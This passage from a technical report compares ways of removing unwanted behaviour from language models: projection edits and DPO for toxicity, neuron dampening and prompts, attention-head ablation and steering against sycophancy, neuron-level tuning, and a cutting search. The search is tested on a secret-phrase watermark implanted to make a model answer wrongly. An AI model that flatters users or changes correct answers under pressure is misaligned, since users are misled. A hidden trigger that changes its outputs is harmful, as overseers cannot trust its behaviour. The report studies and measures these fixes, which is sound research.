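4. They replace the output weights W of the feed-forward blocks in the upper layers with (I − P)W, where P = v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.

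After the edit, these blocks can no longer add information about the input along the chosen directions. Attention heads and the lower layers still can, so the edit doesn't clear those directions from the residual stream.

In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the words most closely associated with the top two directions were mostly swear words. The words for the next two directions concerned general topics such as politics, so removing slightly more directions (a larger k) could have removed useful information. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are very sensitive to the choice of directions.

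DPO training used the same kind of pairs, and all edits used 500 pairs. Toxicity in the table is the Detoxify score, in per cent, for completions of prompts known to provoke abuse.

| GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| ProFS, layers 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS, layers 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| ProFS, layers 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| ProFS, layers 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
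| ProFS without step 2 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

The standard version of ProFS, which edits layers 15 to 24, removed about twice as much toxicity as DPO but raised perplexity by 2.8, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Neither method is clearly more specific on these figures, because the stronger edit also did more damage.

A milder version of ProFS, which edited layers 10 to 20, still removed more toxicity than DPO and raised perplexity by only 0.7. Editing layers 5 to 15 removed less toxicity than DPO and still raised perplexity by 0.4. So for a modest reduction in toxicity, DPO seems to have been slightly more specific in this model, contrary to what the arguments for removal predict. Perplexity is only one measure of damage, though. The experiment also can't show how much damage DPO would do if it reduced toxicity to 27%, because DPO never got that far, and doubling its data to 1,000 pairs made no difference.

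Removing the supposedly toxic directions from the lower layers (1 to 10) raised toxicity by more than half. Leaving out step 2 gave the lowest toxicity in the table, but the model wrote nonsense, much as GPT-2 Small did after gradient ascent.

ProFS has a clearer advantage when examples are scarce or badly labelled. With 50 pairs, it reduced toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of 500 pairs, DPO raised toxicity to 51.4%, above the original model's level, while ProFS still reduced it to 28.2%. Swapping a pair's labels turns its difference t into −t, but the decomposition uses only the product ttᵀ, which is the same for both.

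This robustness has a drawback. ProFS barely uses the labels that mark which text in a pair is toxic, so it removes whatever differs most between the two sets. If the toxic examples were also more informal, the edit might remove some informal language too.

They also tested four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO, and report that ProFS almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO did. They measured capability as the average score on seven tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. Mistral-7B scored 64.2 originally, 65.3 after DPO and 63.6 after ProFS. In the other three models, neither method changed the score by more than 0.6 points. Neither method lowered capability much on these tests, and ProFS didn't preserve it better than DPO.

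Most of this DPO training used artificial pairs that contrast toxic and ordinary text, which is much narrower than the preference data used to train a commercial assistant. In one broader test, Uppaal and colleagues gave each method 500 examples of helpful and harmless answers, which is still very few for preference training. GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, preferred the ProFS model to the unedited Mistral-7B in 78.2% of cases and preferred the DPO model to it in 74.1%.

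ProFS and DPO may be more similar than they look. DPO's first training step changed the weights partly along the same directions that ProFS removes, and the overlap grew with the number of examples. Uppaal and colleagues therefore describe ProFS as a less noisy version of a single DPO step. A full DPO run takes many steps, and the section "What preference training leaves inside the model and what it costs" covers its effect on the neurons that produce toxic text.

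DINM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also starts by looking for the toxic part of a model. According to Uppaal and colleagues, it identifies toxic layers and then fine-tunes them to make non-toxic words more likely, with a constraint that protects the model's answers to harmless prompts. Because DINM fine-tunes these layers, its success wouldn't show that switching them off would have the same result.

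### Editing the model or telling it to be polite

Suau and colleagues also compared AurA with written instructions, using Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions. Without any intervention, the model's toxicity was 0.385. The 11 instructions they tried, which told the model to write politely or avoid harmful content, reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average. The best reduced it to 0.233, but two increased it slightly, including one that explicitly ruled out racist, sexist and toxic content. AurA alone reduced toxicity to 0.175, and combining it with the instruction that worked best alongside it reduced toxicity to 0.131.

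The edit also held up better when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. The instruction that had achieved 0.233 told the model to be positive and always nice. Adding a second instruction to be toxic and mean raised toxicity to 0.372, which removed almost all of the benefit. With AurA and the same two instructions, toxicity was 0.230.

AurA roughly halved toxicity on average across 12 prompts that asked for toxic text. But when a prompt asked the model to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person, toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the toxic comments they used to select the units may not cover unethical or foolish behaviour. Like RLHF, a removal method can miss forms of a behaviour that its examples don't include.

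These results probably understate how well a prompt guardrail can work today, because Falcon-7B-instruct is a small model from 2023 and current assistants follow instructions far more reliably. The comparison of side effects is also incomplete. AurA raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.2 to 13.1, but Suau and colleagues didn't measure whether the prompt instructions made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse.

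### What the scores miss

All three studies measure toxicity with classifiers, whose results can differ widely. When Suau and colleagues compared eight of them, the share of text that each labelled toxic ranged from 6% to 88%. They chose the one whose labels best matched those of Perspective API. That classifier's training data and the comments they used to select the toxic units both came from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from using similar data for both the edit and the test.

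As a check on the automatic scores, human raters compared continuations from seven models with and without AurA. On average, they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons, the original less toxic in 14%, and no difference in the remaining 51%. AurA reduced toxicity by this measure too, but the improvement looks smaller than in the automatic scores.

The same raters found damage that had not shown up in the capability tests. They judged the AurA version less coherent in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the figures were 50% and 7%, although AurA had slightly raised that model's average on the five tests. Some of this loss may be unavoidable in this task, because half of the prompts were toxic and a polite continuation of an abusive sentence can seem out of place even if it is fluent. Coherence fell more often in the cases where AurA had reduced toxicity,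 which is consistent with this explanation.

Averages across tests can also hide a large loss in one ability. AurA lowered Falcon-7B's average by only 2.4 points, but the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. A gain of 5.4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, offset part of this loss in the average.

Some of the TriviaQA loss came from the scoring method. When asked where the Orioles baseball team comes from, the original model answered "Baltimore", while the edited model gave the same answer in a full sentence, which was marked wrong. When Suau and colleagues accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. That is still a substantial loss, but perplexity barely reflected it, rising from 9.0 to 9.5.

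None of the three studies tested programming, advanced mathematics or long conversations. The models they used, all from 2023 or earlier, were weak at these tasks, so the results do not show whether a similar edit would damage the abilities that people now value most in an assistant.

The standard tests also don't check whether an edited model can still discuss abusive language when there is a good reason to. After Uppaal and colleagues used ProFS to remove toxicity from Mistral-7B, the model explained the origin of a swear word and wrote a passage on why slurs are harmful. They checked the first answer only against ChatGPT's, and these two selected examples can't show how often the edited model would fail at such requests.

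## Experiments that remove sycophancy and other assistant habits

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o (see "Hiring tests and deployed assistants"). A classifier can often recognise a toxic sentence without context, but the reply "You're right, I made a mistake" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong.

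*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model agrees with an objection, both when the objection is justified and when it isn't. The researchers asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, questions from TruthfulQA and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model kept a correct answer in 31% of cases and abandoned a correct answer in 21%. It replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in 11% and was wrong both times in 36%. An intervention that made the model ignore every objection would prevent the 21% of cases where it abandoned a correct answer, but also the 11% where it corrected a wrong one.

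### How researchers rank heads and neurons

One way to find the components responsible for sycophancy is probing. Genadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to predict whether the model would give in, then ranked the heads by the classifier's accuracy. However, an accurate probe did not always provide a useful direction for steering. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate and one on an MLP block around layer 10 was 97.3% accurate, but steering along the directions that such probes found did not reduce sycophancy. The model abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers without steering, 41.2% after steering the residual stream and 43.9% after steering the MLP. Steering the top-ranked heads reduced the figure to 34.4%. Hase and colleagues similarly found that locating a fact in a model did not show where best to edit it.

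Activation patching tests more directly whether a component causes the behaviour. Researchers run the model with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, then copy one attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the opinion, that head helped to carry the opinion's influence. Path patching is a narrower version that copies the output only along chosen connections.

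Researchers can also ablate a head and measure what changes. To show that their ranking matters, they should compare the result with ablating the same number of random heads, because any damage can change some answers. Genadi and colleagues ran a similar check on steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the chosen heads cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, but steering heads in random directions also cut it, to 42.7%. About a third of the apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on finding the right direction.

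Looking at what a head attends to is less reliable than ablating it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared the two methods in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the head whose attention shifted most under sycophantic personas barely changed the output. The head with the most specific effect on sycophantic output had no unusual attention pattern, and they found it only by ablating it.

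### Heads that carry the user's opinion

A head that affects a sycophantic answer may simply be one that the model needs for every answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering from MMLU and gave each question to the model in three versions:

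1. The plain version contains only the question and its four options.
2. The misleading version adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".
3. The relabelled version contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the correct letter changes.

They then copied each head's output from the plain run into the other two runs and measured how much of the original answer's lead this restored. For example, the correct answer might lead the wrong one by 4 logits in the plain run and trail it by 2 in the misleading run. If copying one head's output gives the correct answer a lead of 1, it has restored 3 of the 6 lost logits, for a score of 0.5.

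In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the heads that mattered in the relabelled version were in layer 17 or later. The same heads mattered in the misleading version, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Several heads in earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Copying their output into an unrelated question did little to make the user's wrong answer appear there, which suggests that they mostly mark which answer the user prefers and that later heads retrieve it. Ablation might therefore block the opinion before it reaches those later heads.

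Patching the four strongest opinion heads in Llama reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure is 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a misleading opinion. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of all the questions it reliably answered. The other two models needed more heads, and patching ten reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

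These figures show what the heads carry, but patching is not a practical remedy because it requires running the same question without the opinion, which already gives the developer the unbiased answer. Patching also replaces only the part of a head's output that the opinion changed, while ablation removes everything the head does.

Chen and colleagues therefore also set the heads' outputs to zero. In Llama, ablating a single head raised accuracy under misleading opinions by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. The largest gain and loss were 16.0 and 4.9 points in Mistral, and 17.8 and 5.3 points in Gemma. In each model, the largest gain and the largest loss may have come from different heads. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. Chen and colleagues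 don't mention choosing the heads on separate questions from those used to test them, so these results may be somewhat too favourable.

Whether such an ablation is worthwhile depends on how often users state a wrong opinion. In a pessimistic case, ablating one head causes both the 44-point gain and the 6-point loss. Out of 100 questions that Llama reliably answers, a misleading opinion can change about 33 answers, and the ablation would prevent about 14 of those changes. If the user states no opinion, it could lose 6 correct answers. The ablation would then help overall only if at least roughly three in ten questions came with a misleading opinion. The real loss is probably smaller, because Chen and colleagues measured it on questions where the model is easily talked out of its answer. Some of the loss may also come from using zero as the replacement value, which Li and Janson found to do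 much more harm than a well-chosen constant.

The experiment measured capability only by plain accuracy on these questions, so it didn't test whether the ablated model writes or programs as well as before. The misleading opinions were wrong by design, so it also didn't test whether the model still uses a correct opinion from the user. That is a serious omission, because a head that marks the user's preferred answer might also do so when that answer is correct.

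The opinion heads probably existed before Llama was trained to be an assistant, and that training seems to have strengthened them. Seven of the ten strongest in the assistant were also among the ten strongest in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. But the assistant's ten strongest had on average more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051 on the patching score), while the answer-retrieving heads hardly changed.

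### Several kinds of sycophancy

Opinion heads would be a poor target if they responded to only one phrasing of an opinion. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama with free-form trivia questions, with opinions stated after the model had answered, and with descriptions in place of the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). In each case, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before.

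The overlap fell to four of ten when the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, as in "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. Ablating only the opinion heads might therefore leave a model that resists wrong suggestions but still changes correct answers when the user only expresses doubt, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

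Jain and colleagues divided sycophancy differently, by the apparent motive for agreeing. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations with social pressure and used persona prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The resulting texts were hard to tell apart, but from layer 14 onwards a classifier perfectly separated the model's internal states. The three motives describe the personas, and Jain and colleagues don't claim that the model has them.

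They then ablated 96 attention heads, one at a time. Twenty-six were selective for the warm persona, meaning that ablating each one disrupted that persona's output more than 1.5 times as much as the output of the other two. No head was selective for either of the other personas. This makes it doubtful that a developer could remove only approval-seeking or only conflict avoidance by ablating a few heads, at least in this model.

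Jain and colleagues measured disruption by how much the probabilities for the next token changed, so a large disruption might make the answer less sycophantic, more sycophantic or worse in general. Ablating the ten most important heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer's output. The combined effect of ablating the top six was about a fifth of the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the heads do overlapping work or that other parts of the model compensate (self-repair).

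In their experiments with directions, adding eight directions to the model's neutral state reproduced, on average, 98% of the shift towards the approval-seeking persona. But removing a persona's directions while the model was playing that persona changed little. Even with 32 directions, removal had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the layer, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Directions can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, so successful steering is weak evidence that ablation would also work.

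### Steering heads or writing a prompt

Genadi and colleagues compared steering with a prompt guardrail, a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. The steering pushed the top-ranked heads away from the sycophantic direction without disabling them, so the experiment does not test ablation. The last column below gives the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after the user expressed doubt. All figures are percentages.

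| Model and method | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, system prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, heads steered | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, system prompt | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, heads steered | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

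Steering reduced sycophancy more than the prompt did in both models, but the prompt made the first answers more accurate. In Llama, the second answers were about equally accurate with either method.

These figures also show whether steering just made the models repeat their first answers, right or wrong. Before steering, Llama kept 48.3% of its correct first answers, or 25.0% of all questions. Its second answer was correct on 37.2% of questions, so it must have corrected a mistake on 12.2%. By the same calculation, it corrected a mistake on 10.9% after steering, nearly as many as before, while keeping many more of its correct answers. In Gemma, the share of questions on which it corrected a mistake rose from 11.5% to 17.7%.

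Steering's advantage over the prompt was less consistent on other questions. On MMLU, the unchanged Llama abandoned 63.9% of its correct answers, compared with 58.3% with the prompt and 58.8% with steering. Gemma abandoned 52.0% when unchanged, 52.1% with the prompt and 44.4% with steering. The comparison also favours steering because Genadi and colleagues tried many combinations of steering strength and number of heads but only one wording of the prompt. As with Falcon-7B-instruct, tests on such small models may understate what a prompt can do.

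Genadi and colleagues also tested steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier work. This made both its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions were only weakly related, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 would mean no relation.

### Training only the selected parts

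In 2024, Wei Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the opinion-head study) introduced Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, the best-known form of localised fine-tuning for sycophancy. They used path patching to find the heads that most influence sycophancy and trained only those heads on examples of good answers. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues report in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) that the method reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did and preserved general abilities.

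O'Brien and colleagues applied the same idea to MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters:

1. They used SAEs to turn the input of several MLP blocks into sparse features, and trained a probe on these features to recognise sycophantic answers.
2. They translated the probe's weights back into scores for individual neurons and selected the top 3% or so.
3. They fine-tuned only those neurons on factual answers to prompts that push a false belief, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's output.

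They compared the result with pinpoint tuning of 48 heads and with fine-tuning on synthetic data in which the user's opinion does not affect the correct answer. In three of the tests, the user states a view and the model chooses between two answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it chose the sycophantic answer.

| Model and method | Questions on language processing | Political questions | Philosophical questions |
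|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unchanged | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, synthetic data | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neuron-level tuning | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unchanged | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, synthetic data | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, neuron-level tuning | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

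Neuron-level tuning made both models much less sycophantic on two of the tests but more sycophantic on political questions. In the smaller model, political sycophancy rose from 50% to 80%. O'Brien and colleagues write that their method reduced sycophancy on all three tests, but their table shows the increase on political questions. When they selected neurons with a probe on the raw activity instead of SAE features, political sycophancy rose further, to 86% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. Training a small, carefully chosen part of a model can evidently still change its behaviour in unintended ways.

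A score near 50% is also ambiguous. A model that ignores the user's view would score about 50% if the sycophantic answer is right half the time, but so would a model that has lost the ability to choose and picks at random. A test of general ability could help distinguish the two, but O'Brien and colleagues report none. They do warn that it is easy to overtrain so few neurons and cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

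Pinpoint tuning barely changed any of these scores. This may not hold for the method in general, because O'Brien and colleagues generated the training data with a different model, using mathematics and factual questions. The result still shows that a fix for factual questions may not work for opinions. Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data had the least harmful side effects on the smaller model, with no rise in political sycophancy, but no effect on the larger one.

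Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained the model without looking for the components responsible for sycophancy. Their reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys whose organisers don't know the correct answers. The model answers the same true/false question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer earns a high reward if it is more common among the 64 than the predictions implied. The reward also favours accurate predictions.

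Suppose that 40% of the responses are "true" and that every response predicted 25% would be. The first part of the reward for "true" is then log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "false" gets log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. "True" gets more even though it is the minority answer, unlike under a majority vote. Once the predictions are accurate, they account for responses that copy the user's view, so copying is no longer more common than predicted. Under several assumptions about how the model forms its answers, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers get a higher reward on average in large groups, but not that training will make the model honest.

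On 100 held-out true/false questions, the method reduced the share of answers that SmolLM3-3B changed when the user stated a misleading view from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under this pressure from 80% to 93%. The paper describes the result as comparable to pinpoint tuning. Unlike pinpoint tuning, this reward doesn't need correct answers for training. It doesn't need human preferences either, but it takes considerably more computation. So on this small test, a large reduction in sycophancy did not require choosing particular heads.

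If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, they all get a reward of zero and the model stops learning, even if the answer is wrong. Two of the training runs ended in this state. Mytsyk and colleagues scored only answers to two-option questions, so they can't say how the training affected the model's ordinary writing.

### Cutting until a claim stops coming back

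The head studies ablate a list of components and measure what is left of the behaviour. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latents to Wires*, instead keep cutting until they can no longer find the behaviour, then undo the cuts that turn out to be unnecessary. The procedure has five steps:

1. An operator describes the unwanted behaviour in words and writes prompts that elicit it.
2. Another language model reads each failing answer and marks the first words that establish the behaviour, such as the name in a claim of identity.
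3. A method called the Jacobian lens estimates how strongly each component pushes the model towards those words. The search compares this with the component's push in answers without the behaviour, which filters out components that are active everywhere.
4. The search sets the highest-scoring components to zero one by one. It normally keeps a cut that fixes at least one failing prompt and doesn't increase the total number of failures. Then it runs all the prompts again and returns to step 2 if any still fail.
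5. Once no prompt fails, it restores groups of components, starting with those that contributed least, as long as the behaviour stays away and ten general test prompts don't get worse.

Jin and colleagues tested the search on a behaviour with a known location by implanting a watermark in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained eight MLP neurons in layer 30 to make the model wrongly answer "yes" when a prompt contained a secret phrase and asked whether two different strings were equal. The search cut nine components, including two of the trained neurons, and then restored all of them except one trained neuron. With only that neuron set to zero, the watermark no longer appeared on any of 20 test prompts, and the model passed all ten general prompts.

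The search also worked on habits that nobody had implanted for the experiment, such as the model's claims about its own name. When Jin and colleagues removed the components that produced the name "Qwen", the model gave its name as "Alibaba", the company that develops Qwen. The claim of identity disappeared only after they removed more components. Self-repair may explain this, but the model may also have had a separate, weaker association with its developer that appeared once the stronger one was gone. In either case, testing only for the word "Qwen" would have made the first removal look successful.

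The search needed 115 cuts to remove this claim and could later restore 77, leaving 38. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes wrongly identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and four cuts were enough in the end to remove that behaviour. Jin and colleagues also removed claims about when the models' training data ended and how much text they could process. All nine removals of this kind succeeded on the prompts used for the search and on three further prompts for each behaviour.

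The ten general prompts were too easy to reveal all the damage. After the 115 cuts, Qwen still passed all ten, but its score on IFEval had fallen from 82.1 to 74.7. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Undoing the unnecessary cuts raised the score to 79.1, three points below the original. Removing GLM's claim to be Claude lowered its scores by no more than about one point on any of the three benchmarks. The largest lasting loss came from a version of GLM that reasons before answering, after the removal of its claims about how much text it could process. That model also passed all ten general prompts at the end, but its IFEval score was still seven points below the original.

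Spreading a behaviour over more of the model made it much harder to remove. In a second watermark experiment, Jin and colleagues trained eight neurons in each of three layers. The search cut 315 components, but only 7 of them were among the 24 trained neurons. The model's IFEval score fell from 79.5 to 54.3 and recovered only to 64.5 after the search restored 167 components. The model originally passed all ten string-comparison tests, not counting the secret phrase's effect, but passed only six at the end.

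Jin and colleagues see training as the way to add wanted behaviour and cutting components as a complementary way to remove unwanted behaviour. The two watermarks suggest that this division depends on how widely a behaviour is spread across components. The final cuts for the models' claims about themselves ranged from 2 to 38 components, compared with 148 for the dispersed watermark. They didn't try the method on sycophancy, which would be harder because the operator would have to describe when agreement is wrong.

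## Benchmarks that compare internal edits with prompts and fine-tuning

Most removal experiments cover one kind of behaviour and compare only a few methods. Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested internal edits, prompts and fine-tuning on the same tasks, but nearly all of them measure steering towards a concept. The model has to bring up a topic, adopt a tone or play a persona rather than stop doing something. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, but none of its 23 methods is an ablation.

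The results are still indirectly relevant to ablation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) notes that removing a direction amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the model's internal state. Removal hardly changes a state in which the concept is barely present, while ordinary steering pushes every state equally hard and may therefore do more damage. But removal could also be the more damaging of the two because, unlike steering, it deletes distinctions that other tasks may need.

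### From bias features to AxBench

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a case study on reducing social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering SAE features. It is one of the few studies in this group about suppressing an unwanted behaviour. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the steering had unpredictable off-target effects and made the model less coherent at extreme strengths. How well the steering worked also varied greatly between features. Later studies have found the same problems in other models.

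AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, made the comparison with prompts and fine-tuning systematic. It covers 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features, and its subtitle states the main result: "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the user's instruction and how fluent it is. AxBench combines them as a harmonic mean:

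overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any score is zero, so is the overall score. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly, but the formula includes only two side effects, the loss of relevance and fluency. A method could score well on AxBench and still make the model worse at arithmetic or more biased.

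### How SteerScope measures damage

Yang and colleagues released SteerScope in October 2026 to measure more of these side effects. They tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The fine-tuning methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training the model on example answers, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. Neither uses human preferences, so SteerScope does not compare steering with RLHF or DPO.

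The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 500 concepts, a language model writes 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept.
2. The steering and fine-tuning methods learn the concept from these answers, apart from one that uses a ready-made SAE feature. For the main prompting baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept.
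3. The researchers run each adjustable steering method at up to 14 strengths, so that they can compare whole curves instead of one chosen setting.
4. GPT-4o-mini scores how clearly the answers express the concept, from 0 to 2, and eleven other measures record the side effects.

The eleven measures are relevance to the instruction, fluency, MMLU, TruthfulQA, language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems, IFEval, two measures of social bias, the share of harmful requests the model answers unsafely, and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

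To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of the measure and take the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) · sum over the measures of (loss / range)

Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0–2 scale (a loss of 0.20 after dividing by 2), MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55% (a loss of 0.05), and nothing else changes. The composite is then 0.25/11, or about 0.023. As with the capability averages for AurA, averaging can make a serious loss on one measure look small, and a gain on another can hide it.

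### No steering method beat prompting outright

In both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than the main prompting baseline also had a higher composite side effect. For example, A-PSR, a learned steering method, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A developer who needs a very strong effect might accept these side effects.

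The equal weights in the composite are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights evenly from all possibilities, in over 99.8% of cases for each model no other method had both a higher concept score and less damage than prompting. When they favoured weights that concentrate on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore reach a different conclusion.

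The table below shows how much each method raised the concept score and how much it lowered relevance. Both scales run from 0 to 2. The figures come from English prompts and cover 50 concepts, except for SFT, which covers 13 concepts in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
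| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In this test, fine-tuning was less specific than a good prompt. LoRA made the smaller model express the concept slightly more clearly than the tailored prompt did, but reduced relevance nearly three times as much. In the larger model, LoRA led to less clear expression of the concept and still reduced relevance more. SFT had the largest relevance losses in the table, but its figures are less reliable because they cover few concepts.

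Steering along the difference between two averages, a common choice of direction, lost more relevance than the tailored prompt in both models and added less than half as much of the concept. The single SAE feature had even less effect. Researchers use the same kinds of direction and feature for removal, but these results don't show that removal would also fail, because a direction too weak to produce a concept might still carry information the model needs to express it.

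Whether steering beats prompting depends partly on how carefully the prompt is written. The fixed prompt told the model to work in the concept even if it made no sense. In the larger model, it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.04 for the tailored instruction. A-PSR had almost the same concept gain as the fixed prompt, with less than half the relevance loss.

Part of the relevance loss comes from the task, because an answer about cooking will probably drift off topic if the model has to mention an unrelated concept. Stopping a model from insulting people doesn't require this drift, so these figures may overstate the damage done by an edit that suppresses a behaviour.

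Fine-tuning also needed more data. LoRA raised AxBench's overall score in the larger model by 0.69 with all 144 labelled answers per concept, but by only 0.09 in a slightly different test with 24. A-PSR fell from 1.18 to 0.91, and the prompts need no labelled answers. Uppaal and colleagues also found that with 50 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while removing directions still worked.

In the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare lost more relevance when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than when they were in English, while the concept usually appeared about as clearly. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the steering vector, lost 0.34 points of relevance in English and an average of 0.72 in the other languages. The tailored prompt's loss rose less, from 0.11 to 0.20. A developer who tests an edit only in English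 could miss much of the loss.

One SteerScope experiment comes closer to suppression. Some weak pushes towards a concept slightly improved the smaller model's MMLU score. When Yang and colleagues pushed the model away from the concept instead, the improvement disappeared or became a loss. Turning down one concept can therefore reduce general ability somewhat, although a reversed push can go well past zero and ablation can't.

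GPT-4o-mini assigns the concept, relevance and fluency scores. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, AxBench asked five people to rate 30 answers each. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.57). This agreement is only moderate, so small differences between methods in the table may not mean much. SteerScope tested models from 2024, so its results don't show how the methods compare in current assistants.

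### Feature steering and lost accuracy

SteerScope's composite measures average damage over many tests, but not the effect of using a commercial steering tool with its default settings. Sprejer and colleagues tested this with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a written request, such as "be funny", and generates examples with and without the behaviour. It then looks for SAE features that distinguish the two sets and returns a short list of them, with a value to set for each.

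They made 14 such requests, paired each with 171 MMLU questions, and asked the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer fitted the request and how coherent it was. In the prompting condition, they added the request to the prompt.

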